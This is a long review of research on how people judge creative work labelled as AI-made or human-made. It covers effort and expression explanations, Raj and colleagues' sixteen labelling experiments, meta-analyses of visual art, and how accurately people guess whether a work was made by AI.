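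A second experiment with 536 people added photographs of a wooden or metal bowl, and one group saw only the photograph. That group saw about as much love in the bowl as people who read that a factory worker had made it, so the craft description raised perceived love without the factory description lowering it. If AI labels worked the same way, part of the so-called AI penalty would come from human-made labels raising ratings rather than AI labels lowering them. A label experiment needs an unlabeled group to tell the two apart. In a third experiment the effect was stronger in Australia than in China, which resembles the gap between Americans and Indians over Kennedy's sweater.

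The craft result is hard to reconcile with Kreuzbauer and colleagues' explanation. A craftsperson who follows tradition expresses less of herself than an artist with original ideas, yet people saw more love in her work. The two groups of researchers did measure different things, distress over a loss and ratings of an object's value. Still, people may care about a maker's devotion to the work as well as the maker's message.

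Studies differ on whether the idea or the labour counts for more. Li and colleagues (2013) found that young American children tended to say a simple picture belonged to whoever had the idea for it. Burgmer and colleagues (2018) found that adults gave more ownership and money to the person who carried the idea out. The tasks in the adult study took a lot of skill, such as turning someone else's idea into a film.

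### Credit for trying hard

People also judge someone who works harder to be a better person, even when the extra effort achieves nothing. This is called *effort moralization*. Celniker, Gregory and colleagues found it in eight studies with 5,502 people, covering paid work, personal fitness and charity fundraising (*The Moralization of Effort*, 2023).

In *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, Tissot and Roth repeated one of those studies in Germany and Mexico. In the scenario, Justin and Mark work in the same factory. Each man goes as fast as he can and makes about six widgets an hour, and exactly 96 percent of each man's widgets work. The only difference is that the job is easy for Justin and hard for Mark. The 682 participants rated Mark higher on good character, such as honesty (5.23 against 4.95 out of 7), and on commitment, such as dedication (5.72 against 5.48). These effects were mostly smaller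 than in the original study. Participants' age made almost no difference, although Tissot and Roth had expected younger people to care less about pointless effort.

But people thought Justin was clearly more competent (6.12 against 5.23). German participants thought the two men deserved about the same wage, and Mexican participants thought Justin deserved slightly more. Moral credit for effort is therefore separate from judgments of ability or of what the work is worth.

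Celniker and colleagues suggest that people admire even wasted effort because it is a rough guide to whether someone will cooperate, and perhaps a good one, since it is hard to fake. They also found that people were more likely to choose the harder worker as a partner. Bigman and Tamir (2016) found that people who did something wrong looked worse when they put more effort into it, which fits the idea that effort shows how much somebody means what they do. Celniker and colleagues suggest that the habit of admiring effort could also contribute to resistance to automation.

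### What this predicts about AI work

If people infer quality from effort, they should rate AI work lower because it looks effortless. The penalty should be largest where quality is hard to judge, as with the blurry images of armour, and smaller where anyone can check the result. It should also shrink when a person has visibly spent long hours working with the tool. It might vanish when people are thinking about talent, since working quickly doesn't then count against the work.

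In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues asked 70 people, mostly students, which signs of effort they notice in creative work. Videos of the process came first, followed by time spent and written explanations, while visible mistakes mattered less. Although 72.9 percent said they would pay more for human-made work, this is weak evidence for a premium because participants saw examples with effort cues before being asked, the question was yes or no, and nobody had to pay anything. Abel's readers, who did have to give up money or time, showed no such preference. Sultana and colleagues also report that effort cues improved people's view of AI work, but they had no comparison group without the cues.

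The expression account instead predicts a penalty that depends on what the AI has made. It predicts a penalty for a premium vase or a painting whose idea came from software, little or none for wallpaper or a cheap vase, and none for a route planner or a spreadsheet formula. It also allows heavy use of machines if a person supplied the expression, as the designer did for the machine-made vases. The poem study in which the AI label lowered enjoyment of first-person poems but hardly affected third-person ones fits this account better than the effort heuristic. ChatGPT's effort was the same for both, but only the first-person poems seem to present somebody's own feelings.

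Kreuzbauer and colleagues, however, limit their theory to physical objects, explicitly excluding literature and music because no single object holds the maker's expression. Applying the theory to a poem on a screen would require dropping the condition that the work be a unique physical piece and keeping only the condition that a person is expressing something. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a paper on AI art, uses a looser notion, a "human trace" of intention, effort or authorship that people look for behind a work.

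When someone prompts an AI to make something, the person supplies the idea and the AI does the labour. People who value ideas most should therefore give the prompter much of the credit, while people who value skilled execution should give very little. Writing a long series of detailed instructions should earn the prompter more credit for both the idea and the execution.

Effort moralization predicts disapproval of AI use even where the other accounts predict none. Suppose two employees hand in equally accurate reports, one after a day's work and the other after ten minutes with a chatbot. The reports serve a practical purpose, so neither should lose value because of how it was made. But colleagues may think less of the second employee's character. They may also give that employee less credit for competence than someone who worked that fast unaided, because the speed came from the chatbot.

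## How an AI label changes ratings of creative work

The effort account predicts that people will mark down almost any AI text, while the expression account predicts this mainly for writing that seems to need a person's feelings behind it. Raj and colleagues, who ran the poem study, spent much of 16 experiments looking for conditions under which the AI disclosure penalty disappears. They preregistered every experiment and tested 27,491 people in the United States. On average, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise score 4.7 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points.

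### Sixteen attempts to find an exception

| What the researchers varied | Experiments | People | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writing (point of view, emotion, characters) | 5 | 13,099 | No consistent change |
| The instructions (judge it as art, or for objective quality) | 1 | 3,590 | No change |
| The description of the AI | 5 | 6,006 | No consistent change |
| The description again, with a measure of mixed feelings | 2 | 1,703 | No change |
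| Whether a person worked with the AI | 3 | 3,093 | No change |

The poem study suggested that an AI label lowers ratings mainly for first-person writing, as the expression account predicts. The experiment with 2,753 readers gave that idea less support, because the label also clearly lowered ratings of third-person stories. First-person stories did slightly worse than third-person ones on enjoyment, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they did no worse on creativity or quality.

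Another 2,755 people read a poem or a piece of prose that was happy, sad or emotionally neutral. Neither the format nor the emotion reliably changed the penalty for an AI label. The penalty was also weak here. For the neutral texts, which were the baseline, Raj and colleagues found that the label lowered enjoyment but found no drop in creativity or quality.

The researchers then replaced the people in the stories with other kinds of characters. They expected the AI label to bring the largest penalty for stories about people, because such stories seem to call for an author who knows what being human is like. Among 2,739 readers, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens on creativity and enjoyment, but not on quality. Contrary to their prediction, stories about animals took much the same penalty as stories about people. A second version, with 3,510 readers, added robots and made the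 non-human characters less like people. The smaller penalty for alien stories disappeared, and animal stories now took a larger penalty than stories about people on creativity and quality. An experiment with three ratings and several kinds of character will produce some differences by chance, and the alien result was probably one of them.

Changing the reader's task also did little to reduce the penalty for an AI label. In the next experiment, which had 3,590 participants, the penalty was about the same whether people judged a story's artistry or its objective quality and coherence.

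One experiment tested whether people mark AI down less after learning more about it, as they might if they had underestimated it. Participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, its reasoning abilities or, for comparison, quantum computing. None of the articles changed the penalty. Five experiments humanised the AI with details such as a name and a gender, and later versions added a picture. In one, with 864 people, the humanised AI received a larger penalty than the plain one. The other four found no such difference, although one used even more human language to describe the AI.

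The experiment with 864 people also included a small behavioural test. Readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, and the label did not change how many did. Abel's readers likewise rated the AI story lower but paid and worked no less to finish it. Ten cents is a weak test, but in both experiments the penalty appeared in readers' ratings without reducing what they gave up to keep reading.

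An average can also hide mixed feelings. A reader might find an AI story both impressive and off-putting, and give it a middling score for that reason. To check, Raj and colleagues asked for separate ratings of a story's good qualities (*P*) and bad qualities (*N*), each on a four-point scale, and combined them:

ambivalence = (*P* + *N*) ÷ 2 − |*P* − *N*|

Someone who gives 4 for both the good and the bad qualities has an ambivalence score of 4, the highest possible. Someone who gives 4 for the good qualities and 1 for the bad has a score of −0.5. The AI label lowered the story's appeal but did not change ambivalence, so readers seem simply to have liked it less.

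The last group of experiments added a human author. In an earlier experiment, the gap between ratings of the "AI" story and the "human" story shrank when the researchers described AI as a tool. In that version the human author had also used AI, and the gap shrank because the human's rating dropped.

The clearest of the follow-ups used five short stories that won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. This also answers the objection that ChatGPT's own stories were just not very good. Each of 1,572 people read one winner and learned that the author was a person, an AI model, or a person using an AI model. Compared with the first group, the AI label lowered the story's appeal by 0.393 points and the collaboration label lowered it by 0.390. The effort heuristic would put the collaboration somewhere in the middle, since a person who writes with AI presumably does more work than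 an AI alone. Readers seem instead to have asked only whether AI was involved. (The label did not tell them how much of the story the person wrote, so they may have assumed the worst.)

Raj and colleagues measured perceived authenticity, their preferred explanation, in eight of the 16 experiments. When they controlled for it, the penalty disappeared in every case except the creativity ratings in the first alien experiment, where it shrank but remained. In some experiments, other perceptions, such as whether the author seemed to understand human feelings, explained the penalty about as well.

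It is also unclear what the authenticity ratings mean. If many readers take "authentic" to mean "by a person", then someone who gives a low authenticity score to a story labelled as AI is mostly repeating the label. The statistical fit would then be excellent but would explain little. A more informative test would be whether human stories that readers consider inauthentic, such as ghostwritten memoirs, lose as much in ratings as AI stories do.

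### The paper that found no penalty for stories

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), described two experiments. In the first, 1,383 people read a ChatGPT story about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*. Half of the stories were fiction and half were fact, and the researchers told readers that the writer was either ChatGPT or "an author". Unlike in their later work, the label had no meaningful effect on ratings of enjoyment, creativity or quality. The second experiment was the poem study, which became one of the 16. The researchers left the first experiment out of the 16 because it included non-fiction, and say that adding it back hardly changes the overall result.

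The explanation at the time was that these stories escaped the AI-label penalty because they made no attempt to convey a human experience. Later experiments count against this, because the label also lowered ratings of ordinary third-person stories. The inclusion of non-fiction doesn't explain the result either, since the penalty was no larger for the fictional half than for the factual half.

The experiment was large enough to detect a typical penalty. The enjoyment gap among its 1,383 participants was almost exactly zero, and a sample of that size can usually place the true gap within about a tenth of a standard deviation. The later average penalty of 6.2 percent is about a fifth of a standard deviation, if answers vary as much as they did in the poem study. Novelty may have helped the AI, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and people may have been impressed that it could write a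 story at all, though the poems date from the same month and were still rated lower when labeled as AI-written.

The remaining possible explanation is the stories' subjects. Readers of a story about the moon landing may hardly think about who is telling it. The label's effect varied a little by topic, leaning in the AI's favour for Earhart and the moon and against it for the *Mona Lisa*. If this explanation is right, the penalty depends on whether a piece of writing makes people think about its author, and changing a narrator from "she" to "I" is only a crude way of doing that.

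Across all 16 experiments, familiarity with AI made no consistent difference to the penalty. In the early paper, people who knew AI tools well marked down the first-person poems less than others did, a hint that the penalty would fade.

### Pictures lose more meaning than beauty

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pools the results of existing experiments in a meta-analysis. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on perception, such as how colourful a picture looks (six studies), and on feeling, which includes liking and beauty (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on meaning, which includes judgments of skill, creativity and profundity (26 studies).

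In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) found that labeling a picture as AI-made lowered ratings of its profundity and monetary value more than ratings of its beauty. They took 30 AI-generated images from the website Artbreeder and randomly labeled each one "human-created" or "AI-created" for each viewer. In the first of two experiments, 149 people rated the images, and those labeled "human-created" scored higher on every question. The effect size was 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for monetary value.

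This pattern fits the expression account, since a missing author should matter most for meaning. It also fits the effort account, because people infer skill and price from the work that went into a piece. The size of the penalty on each question therefore doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

De Rooij found a lot of variation between studies. Some of it tracked features he could identify, which Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, describes:

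- Older participants showed a stronger bias than younger ones.
- Pictures of recognisable things suffered less than abstract ones on meaning, but more on emotional connection.
- Online experiments found a stronger bias than experiments in laboratories or galleries.

Much variation remained after he accounted for such features, and he concludes that the bias is unlikely to be built into how people respond to AI art in general.

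The age result may not mean that the bias will disappear as older generations die. Meta-analyses usually compare the average ages of different samples, which can differ in other ways too. For example, laboratory studies often recruit students, so young samples and laboratory settings tend to go together. The age pattern is also hard to find within single studies. Bellaiche and colleagues saw no relation between age and the size of the bias in their first experiment, and Raj and colleagues found no consistent differences by age or any other demographic feature.

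Young people can show the bias in a laboratory. In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 60 Chinese students, whose average age was 21, rate 80 AI-made paintings in person. The students rated paintings labeled as AI-made lower for creativity, aesthetic value, delicacy and liking than those labeled as human-made. Each painting had the same label for every student, so the human-labeled set might just have been better. But when 62 people rated the paintings without labels, their ratings of the two sets did not reliably differ.

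### Effort, story and the belief that only people create

Bellaiche and colleagues went furthest in separating the possible reasons. In their second experiment, 148 people rated the same 30 images and also said how much effort each seemed to have taken, how easily they could imagine a story in it, how much emotion it stirred and how personally meaningful it was. The AI label lowered all of these ratings. The researchers then asked how the label's effect on liking depended on the others. From their estimates, the liking gap between a human-labeled picture and an AI-labeled one, both of which the viewer found equally moving and meaningful, is

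gap = −0.28 + (0.12 × effort) − (0.09 × story),

where effort and story run from 1 to 5 and a positive gap favours the human label. A picture with a middling 3 on both gets −0.19, so the AI-labeled version comes out slightly ahead. A picture that seems to have taken enormous effort (5) but tells no story (1) gets +0.23 in favour of the human.

AI pictures got lower ratings overall, but they can score higher in this equation. It compares pictures that people saw as equal in effort, story, emotion and meaning, and the AI label had already lowered those perceptions. The same reversal appeared for ChatGPT's stories at equal perceived effort and for the algorithm's glass vases at equal perceived expression. This suggests that people rate AI work lower mainly because they think it lacks these qualities.

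Liking was more strongly related to perceived effort under the human label and to story under the AI label. Each extra point of perceived effort went with 0.23 more liking for a human-labeled picture but only 0.11 more for an AI-labeled one. Each extra point of story went with 0.14 more liking under the human label and 0.23 more under the AI label. Bellaiche and colleagues suggest that the effort heuristic may apply only to human products, but the 0.11 increase is still reliably above zero. For ratings of a picture's worth, which the AI label lowered most, perceived effort counted about equally under both labels.

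The story result is harder to explain. Perhaps viewers expect an AI picture to be empty and are pleasantly surprised when it isn't, but give a human picture less credit for meeting their expectations. These are only correlations, and how much viewers liked a picture may have influenced their ratings of its effort and story.

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people in which the same work seemed less creative with an AI label than with a human one, and this in turn reduced awe. The bias was larger among people who believed more strongly that creativity is uniquely human. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) reports that in the third experiment, participants who scored low on this belief showed no bias.

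Millet and colleagues argue that AI art threatens people's belief that humans are special, and that people rate it lower to protect that belief. But the data also allow an explanation that doesn't involve threat. Someone who thinks machines can't be creative, and who learns that a machine made a painting, will reasonably infer that the painting isn't very creative.

The evidence on threat is split. In two experiments, Raj and colleagues measured whether AI authorship threatened readers' sense of identity, and found that authenticity accounted for the penalty but identity threat did not. Zhang and colleagues report that a sense of existential threat from AI made the bias worse. Each finding may hold in its own setting, since the two groups studied different threats, different people and different kinds of work.

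Studies also disagree about whether objective standards reduce the bias against work labeled as AI-made. Zhang and colleagues found that the bias shrank when people judged by scientific rather than artistic criteria, but in Raj and colleagues' experiment, telling readers to judge a story's objective quality had no effect. The results probably differ because Zhang's team compared different types of task, while Raj's readers were judging a short story whatever their instructions. This suggests that people mind AI less when the work itself is practical, and that instructions to judge objectively don't make readers treat a short story as practical work.

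### Do people mark AI work down or human work up?

Bellaiche and colleagues acknowledge that their "anti-AI bias" could just as well be called a pro-human bias. The difference matters to artists because the spread of AI art could make a human painting worth more if audiences rate human work higher when AI is around, but not if they only rate AI work lower. As with the bowls, comparing ratings under an AI label with ratings under a human label can't show which is happening.

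The image experiment with a *d* of 0.51, in which everyone saw both labels, was the first of six in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023). In the second, 415 people saw the same images with no labels, with all of them labeled as AI-made, or with a warning that some were AI-made. People who saw AI labels still rated the images as less skilful and less expensive than people who saw no labels did. But ratings of complexity and colour, which had been lower for AI-labeled images in the first experiment, no longer differed reliably. De Rooij's small effect on perception, which rests on only six studies, may therefore be partly due to designs in which people compare labels side by side.

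Later experiments found that an AI label on one work can also raise ratings of a human-labelled work shown after it. Horton and colleagues showed people two paintings, supposedly for sale at a private gallery. The second was always labelled human-made, and people rated it higher when the first was labelled AI-made than when both were labelled human-made. This held for aesthetic ratings in one experiment with 405 people, and for creativity ratings in two more, with 789 and 709. People's attitudes to AI did not explain the effect.

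A German experiment from May 2023 compared the two designs by having 952 people rate 20 images from the generator Midjourney. Some saw only AI labels, some saw only human labels, and the rest saw ten of each in mixed order. The mixed groups have two averages in each column because the images came in two sets whose labels were swapped between groups.

| | Would buy it: human label | Would buy it: AI label | Attractive: human label | Attractive: AI label |
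|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw one label only | 3.17 | 3.07 | 3.98 | 3.91 |
| Saw both labels | 3.31, 3.45 | 3.09, 3.15 | 4.18, 4.37 | 4.01, 4.08 |

Among people who saw only one label, the differences in ratings between AI-labeled and human-labeled images were too small to distinguish from chance. Among those who saw both, the AI-labeled images scored about the same as in the first group, and the human-labeled ones scored higher. The researchers concluded that people did not devalue AI art but rated human art higher when AI art was present.

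The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Each single-label average came from about 230 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small penalty. The gap in buying intentions was 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.10 in the AI's favour to 0.27 against it. Raj and colleagues repeatedly found a penalty in experiments where each person read one text with one label. Horton and colleagues also found one for the first painting people saw, before they had anything to compare it with.

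Studies of AI in general show the same pattern. *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis file of a meta-analysis of 72 articles on all kinds of AI, from medical advice to entertainment, reports an average effect of −0.19 when different people judged the AI and the human, and −0.38 when the same people judged both. Judging both seems to roughly double the penalty, and part of the increase comes from higher ratings for humans. However, the two averages come from different studies, which differ in more than their design.

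In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with conflicting results. In one, 250 people rated art on a scale, and in the other, 102 people chose between two works. The researchers conclude that rating works one at a time is not sensitive enough to detect a preference that a forced choice reveals, and that choosing is closer to how people encounter art.

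One could reply that the choice creates the preference. A viewer who sees "AI" and "human" side by side may start thinking about artists losing their jobs, which they wouldn't have considered when looking at a single picture. Both replies may be correct for different settings. A buyer browsing an online shop with filters for AI and human work is comparing the two, unlike a reader halfway through a novel. There may be a similar difference in the effort experiments, where the effect was clearer for the pair of paintings than for the single poem.

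Comparison might also explain why findings on human–AI collaboration conflict. Raj and colleagues' readers rated work by a person who used AI no higher than work by AI alone. In Horton and colleagues' sixth experiment, 527 people valued a collaborative painting less than a human one but more than an AI one. Each participant had just rated a painting by a person or by an AI. They credited the human partner in the collaboration with 54 percent of the work if that first painting was by an AI, but 37 percent if it was by a person.

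### Labels, samples and models

Most of these experiments used labels that nobody would write outside a laboratory. Horton and colleagues told people that a program "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord". According to Dolan, De Rooij objects that this presents AI as a rival artist when most artists use it as a material, and that it may raise fears of machines replacing people. If so, the experiments overstate the reaction to the way artists actually use AI.

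Raj and colleagues partly answer him, since they found the full penalty even when the label said a person had used the AI as a tool. But "using an AI model" covers everything from fixing commas to pasting in whole chapters. Messer (2024), in *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, found that people accept AI more readily when it supplies the idea than when it carries out the work. This is a problem for the expression account, under which the idea should matter more, but it fits the responses of the adults who gave more ownership to whoever carried out an idea.

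Labeling experiments can also underestimate the penalty for AI authorship. Readers who are told that an AI wrote a prize-winning story may not believe it, and their ratings make the measured penalty smaller than the penalty for work that people believe is AI-made.

Prices in these studies are also mostly hypothetical. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, the AI label cut a painting's estimated value by 62 percent, ten times the average fall in Raj and colleagues' ratings, but participants spent no money. They may have been guessing what other buyers would pay.

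The samples are mostly online volunteers. PsyPost notes that Raj and colleagues' participants came from a platform whose users tend to be comfortable with technology, which might make them more favorable to AI than the general public. But online studies of visual art found a stronger bias than studies in laboratories and galleries did, possibly because people viewing images at home have little to go on except the label, while gallery visitors have much more to look at. De Rooij has funding to test the bias in more realistic settings and expected first results in late 2026.

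Horton and colleagues collected their first data in 2017 and 2018, and Raj and colleagues used ChatGPT texts from March 2023 to June 2024, so the AI systems in these experiments are well behind current models. Better output should not by itself remove the penalty for an AI label, though, because each experiment held the work constant and the label lowered ratings of the prize-winning stories too. People's associations with "written by AI" may have changed, however.

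The general meta-analysis, which covers articles up to 2023, shows that the average reaction to AI became less negative, moving from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onward. Emotional reactions remained negative, at −0.17, while judgments of ability had reached about zero. Ratings of creative work depend more on emotional reactions, which may be why they have been slower to improve. Raj and colleagues found no sign that the bias faded over the 15 months they studied, and Zhang and colleagues, who began their experiments after December 2024, still found it.

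The unlabeled group has also become a weaker baseline over time. Horton and colleagues assumed that people would take unlabeled images for human work, and in their pre-test most people did. Viewers who now half expect any picture to be AI-generated may apply part of the penalty even without a label.

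## What people assume when there is no label

Outside the laboratory, pictures and poems rarely come with reliable information about who made them, so people have to make an assumption. Often they seem to assume a person without thinking about it, as most viewers did in Horton and colleagues' pre-test. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yang, Liu, He and Chu showed 276 people a shopping page for either a power bank or a perfume. On the power bank page, marking the picture "AI-generated" lowered its perceived authenticity by about half a point, while marking it "human-generated" changed nothing, as one would expect if viewers already assumed a person had made it. But the AI mark had no reliable effect across the two products together, so people may have paid little attention to either mark.

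### How often people guess right

In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on Astral Codex Ten and asked readers which were made by people and which by AI. The 24 human pictures were respected works ranging from the 1400s to digital art. The other 26 came from AI image generators, and Alexander had left out images with obvious defects such as malformed hands. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the answers of all 11,123 people who took the test. The median respondent got 60 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Respondents mistook AI pictures for human work 42 percent of the time and correctly identified human pictures 63 percent of the time.

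The participants were blog readers who chose to take a test about AI, so they probably knew more about it than most people. But the pictures were deliberately hard, and image generators have improved since.

*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024) reviews the literature and reports that people often do no better than chance at identifying faces, videos, artworks, poems and prose made by newer AI systems, even when they feel sure of their answers. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024), 201 people rated 40 images. They could not reliably tell the AI images from the human-made ones, and they liked the AI images more. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, people trying to lose weight mistook half of the AI-written messages for a human coach's.

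People also mistake human writing for AI work. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters judged 30 texts that people had written without AI help. They classified 13 as AI work, 12 as a mixture, and only five as purely human. Choosing among five categories is harder than choosing between two, but mistaking 13 of 30 human texts for AI work is still a high error rate.

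### Favourites look human

After the guessing, Alexander's test asked people to name their favourite picture. Chen and colleagues analysed the 9,152 respondents who named a favourite and had also judged who made it. Of these, 76.6 percent had called their favourite human-made. Everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time.

That raw gap could have uninteresting causes. Some people say "human" more readily than others, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone. The researchers therefore compared each person's answer about their favourite with that person's answers about the other pictures, and with other people's answers about the same picture. In words, their model is

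chance of answering "human" = the person's general tendency + the picture's general appearance + 22.1 points if the picture is the person's favourite.

If 40 percent of people call a picture human, and a respondent says "human" 5 points more often than average, the model predicts a 45 percent chance that this respondent will call the picture human. The chance rises to about 67 percent if the picture is their favourite.

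Respondents were more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was one of their favourites, by 21.8 points for AI-made pictures and 22.4 points for human-made ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was true of all 50 pictures. Even *Ancient Gate*, which nearly everyone identified as AI-made, was judged human-made by 22 percent of the people who favoured it and 9 percent of everyone else. As a result, respondents were about 21 points more accurate about human-made favourites than about other human-made pictures, and about 21 points less accurate about AI-made favourites than about other AI-made pictures.

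Recognition doesn't explain this, because the extra was 22.6 points among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. Someone who loves a famous painting may also know who painted it, but nobody can recognise an AI picture as a known human work. A taste for one style doesn't explain it either, because the extra was still 19 to 20 points when the researchers compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human.

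The comparison adjusts for general habits, but not for one person's response to one picture. A viewer who sees purpose in the brushwork of *Riverside Cafe* may, for that reason, both like it more and be more likely to guess that a person made it. The order of the questions doesn't help separate the two judgments, because respondents named their favourite last and may have chosen it from the pictures they had already marked as human. So the 22.1 points measure how closely the two judgments go together, but don't show which, if either, causes the other.

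Whether people liked a picture was a poor guide to whether an AI had made it. AI pictures made up 55.6 percent of favourites, slightly more than their share of the other pictures. The most popular favourite was *Riverside Cafe*, an AI picture chosen by 642 people.

### What people who dislike AI art chose

The test also asked for an opinion of AI art on an artistic level, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

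| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Took their AI-made favourite for human work | Other people who took those pictures for human work | Extra for a favourite (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 54% | 24.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 52% | 24.7 |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 47% | 22.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 43% | 21.0 |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 38% | 16.6 |

People who loathed AI art still chose an AI-made favourite 47 percent of the time, not far below the 52 percent expected from picking at random. Four in five of those who did thought a person had made the picture. Only about one in ten of the most hostile group chose an AI picture that they had also marked as AI, compared with about a quarter of the keenest group. The hostile group's choices were mostly consistent with their dislike of AI art and their guesses about who made each picture, but many of those guesses were wrong.

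The most hostile group was the most accurate of the five on the test, at 63.9 percent, yet its members recognised their own AI-made favourite as AI only 20 percent of the time. Selection probably accounts for much of this, since people who avoid pictures they suspect are AI will end up with AI pictures they didn't suspect. The fourth column supports this reading, because the AI pictures they chose also looked human to most other people. But selection by looks doesn't explain all of it, because with the picture held constant, the most hostile respondents were still 8.9 points more likely than the keenest to believe that their AI-made favourite was human.

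### Poems rated before the guess

Porter and Machery reversed the order of the questions in their poetry experiment. Their third group, 230 people who saw no author's name, rated each of ten poems on 14 qualities before guessing who had written it. Five of the poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and ChatGPT wrote the other five in the styles of other poets.

These readers correctly guessed whether a poem was written by AI or a human 47.3 percent of the time, slightly below chance. They called the AI poems human 61 percent of the time and the human poems human 55 percent of the time. They also rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 out of 7 compared with 4.18 for the human poems.

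Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality went with an 11.5-point higher chance that the reader would call it human. The figure was almost the same for AI poems (11.7) and human poems (11.4). Quality was a misleading sign of human authorship in this set, because the better-liked poems were mostly ChatGPT's.

Because participants gave their ratings before judging authorship, they can't have picked their favourites from works they had already called human, but this doesn't show that they liked a work before forming a view about its author. The consent page had told them that the study was about perceptions of authorship, so many were probably wondering about the author from the opening line.

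### Why liking and a human maker go together

Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider four explanations, and more than one may be true.

*Belief shapes enjoyment.* On this account, people enjoy a work more when they think a person made it, just as they do when it is labeled as human-made. The link between belief and enjoyment should then be strongest among people who dislike AI art, and the last column of the table shows that it is. The size of the link is also about right. Readers who saw no name rated the poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-made, and telling readers that a known poet, not an AI program, had written the poems raised ratings of how good they were by 0.81 points. But the 0.81 includes the prestige of the poets' names, so believing that an ordinary person wrote a poem probably raises ratings by less, and something else probably explains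 part of the 0.89.

People may treat their enjoyment of a work as evidence that a human made it, reasoning that if a picture moves them, somebody must have meant something by it. Some do this deliberately. For 1,209 respondents, the main strategy in the picture test was to judge good or creative art as human, and one person explained an answer with "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". In the poetry data, readers whose explanations mentioned beauty, emotion or meaning had called the poem human 90 percent of the time, though only 8.5 percent of explanations used such words. If this account is right, people with no aversion to AI art should also be more likely to judge a work human when they enjoy it. The group keenest on AI art did show such a link, of 16.6 points, but the survey didn't ask whether they valued human authorship, so they may still have done so.

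The link between enjoying a work and believing a human made it was about as strong among people who looked for technical errors, such as extra fingers (23.4 points), as among those who judged by merit (23.8 points). If people inferred a human maker from their enjoyment only as a conscious strategy, the link should have been weaker among those who looked for errors. Either people make the inference without noticing, or another process explains the link.

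*A third perception raises both judgments.* A viewer might sense intention in a picture, and so both like it and think a human made it. The evidence on recognition rules out perceptions that only human work can evoke, but AI pictures can evoke a sense of intention too.

*People answer consistently.* A reader who has called a poem wonderful may feel awkward about attributing it to a machine. Chamberlain and colleagues, whose study Chen and colleagues discuss, had 65 people rate 60 images and sort them into computer-generated and man-made, with some people rating first and others sorting first. The images that people sorted as computer-generated got lower ratings in both orders. This would happen if people wanted their answers to be consistent, but also if they formed the two judgments together.

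An experiment could separate the second explanation from the first. People in a good mood rate their whole lives more highly, unless somebody points out where the mood came from. Similarly, if viewers treat pleasure as evidence of a human maker, telling them that the pleasure comes from something else, such as the music in the room, should weaken the link between liking a work and guessing "human". If belief drives enjoyment, telling them this should have little effect on the link. Nobody has yet reported running this test with AI art.

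### When suspicion falls on real photographs

In August 2026, the user-experience research firm Nielsen Norman Group published a study that comes closer to ordinary browsing. According to Pipeline Mag, whose articles are written by AI, the researcher Rachel Banawa showed 77 adults in the United States six versions of a consulting firm's homepage that differed only in the main photograph. Three photographs came from ChatGPT Images 2.0 and three from stock libraries, and participants weren't told which were which. They looked at each page for ten seconds and then rated how trustworthy and professional it seemed.

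Scores for real and AI-generated photographs did not differ significantly, though a sample of 77 could miss a small difference. Participants who guessed that a photograph was AI-generated rated the whole site lower, whether or not they were right. One of them said of a real photograph of people that "the image seems again like its fake/AI generated".

Pipeline Mag concludes that suspecting AI leads people to rate a page lower. That is plausible, but the study did not assign suspicion at random, and visitors who already find a page unconvincing may blame AI. The published account also omits the number of people who suspected AI and any significance test for the lower ratings. Most participants didn't think it important to comment on whether a picture was AI-generated, so suspicion may be fairly uncommon when people aren't asked to guess.

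Better evidence comes from *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), an experiment that varied the true origin and the stated origin of professional-looking headshots separately. The 817 participants, all adults in the United States, rated the AI-generated headshots higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but rated a picture lower when told that AI had made it.

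Authenticity intuitions depend on what people believe about a work's origin, and without a label that belief is often wrong. When respondents called a picture "generic", "soulless" or something similar, they had marked it as AI 78 percent of the time, so an illustrator with a bland style can face the AI penalty without ever having used AI. AI work that people like tends to escape the penalty because they credit it to a person.

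## Sincerity and trust when AI speaks or decides

People can enjoy a picture without thinking about who made it, but when they receive an apology, medical advice or a hiring decision, they have to judge whether the speaker means it and whether to rely on it. Moral authenticity, or seeming to act from one's own values, therefore matters more in these cases.

### Do algorithms seem to lack values?

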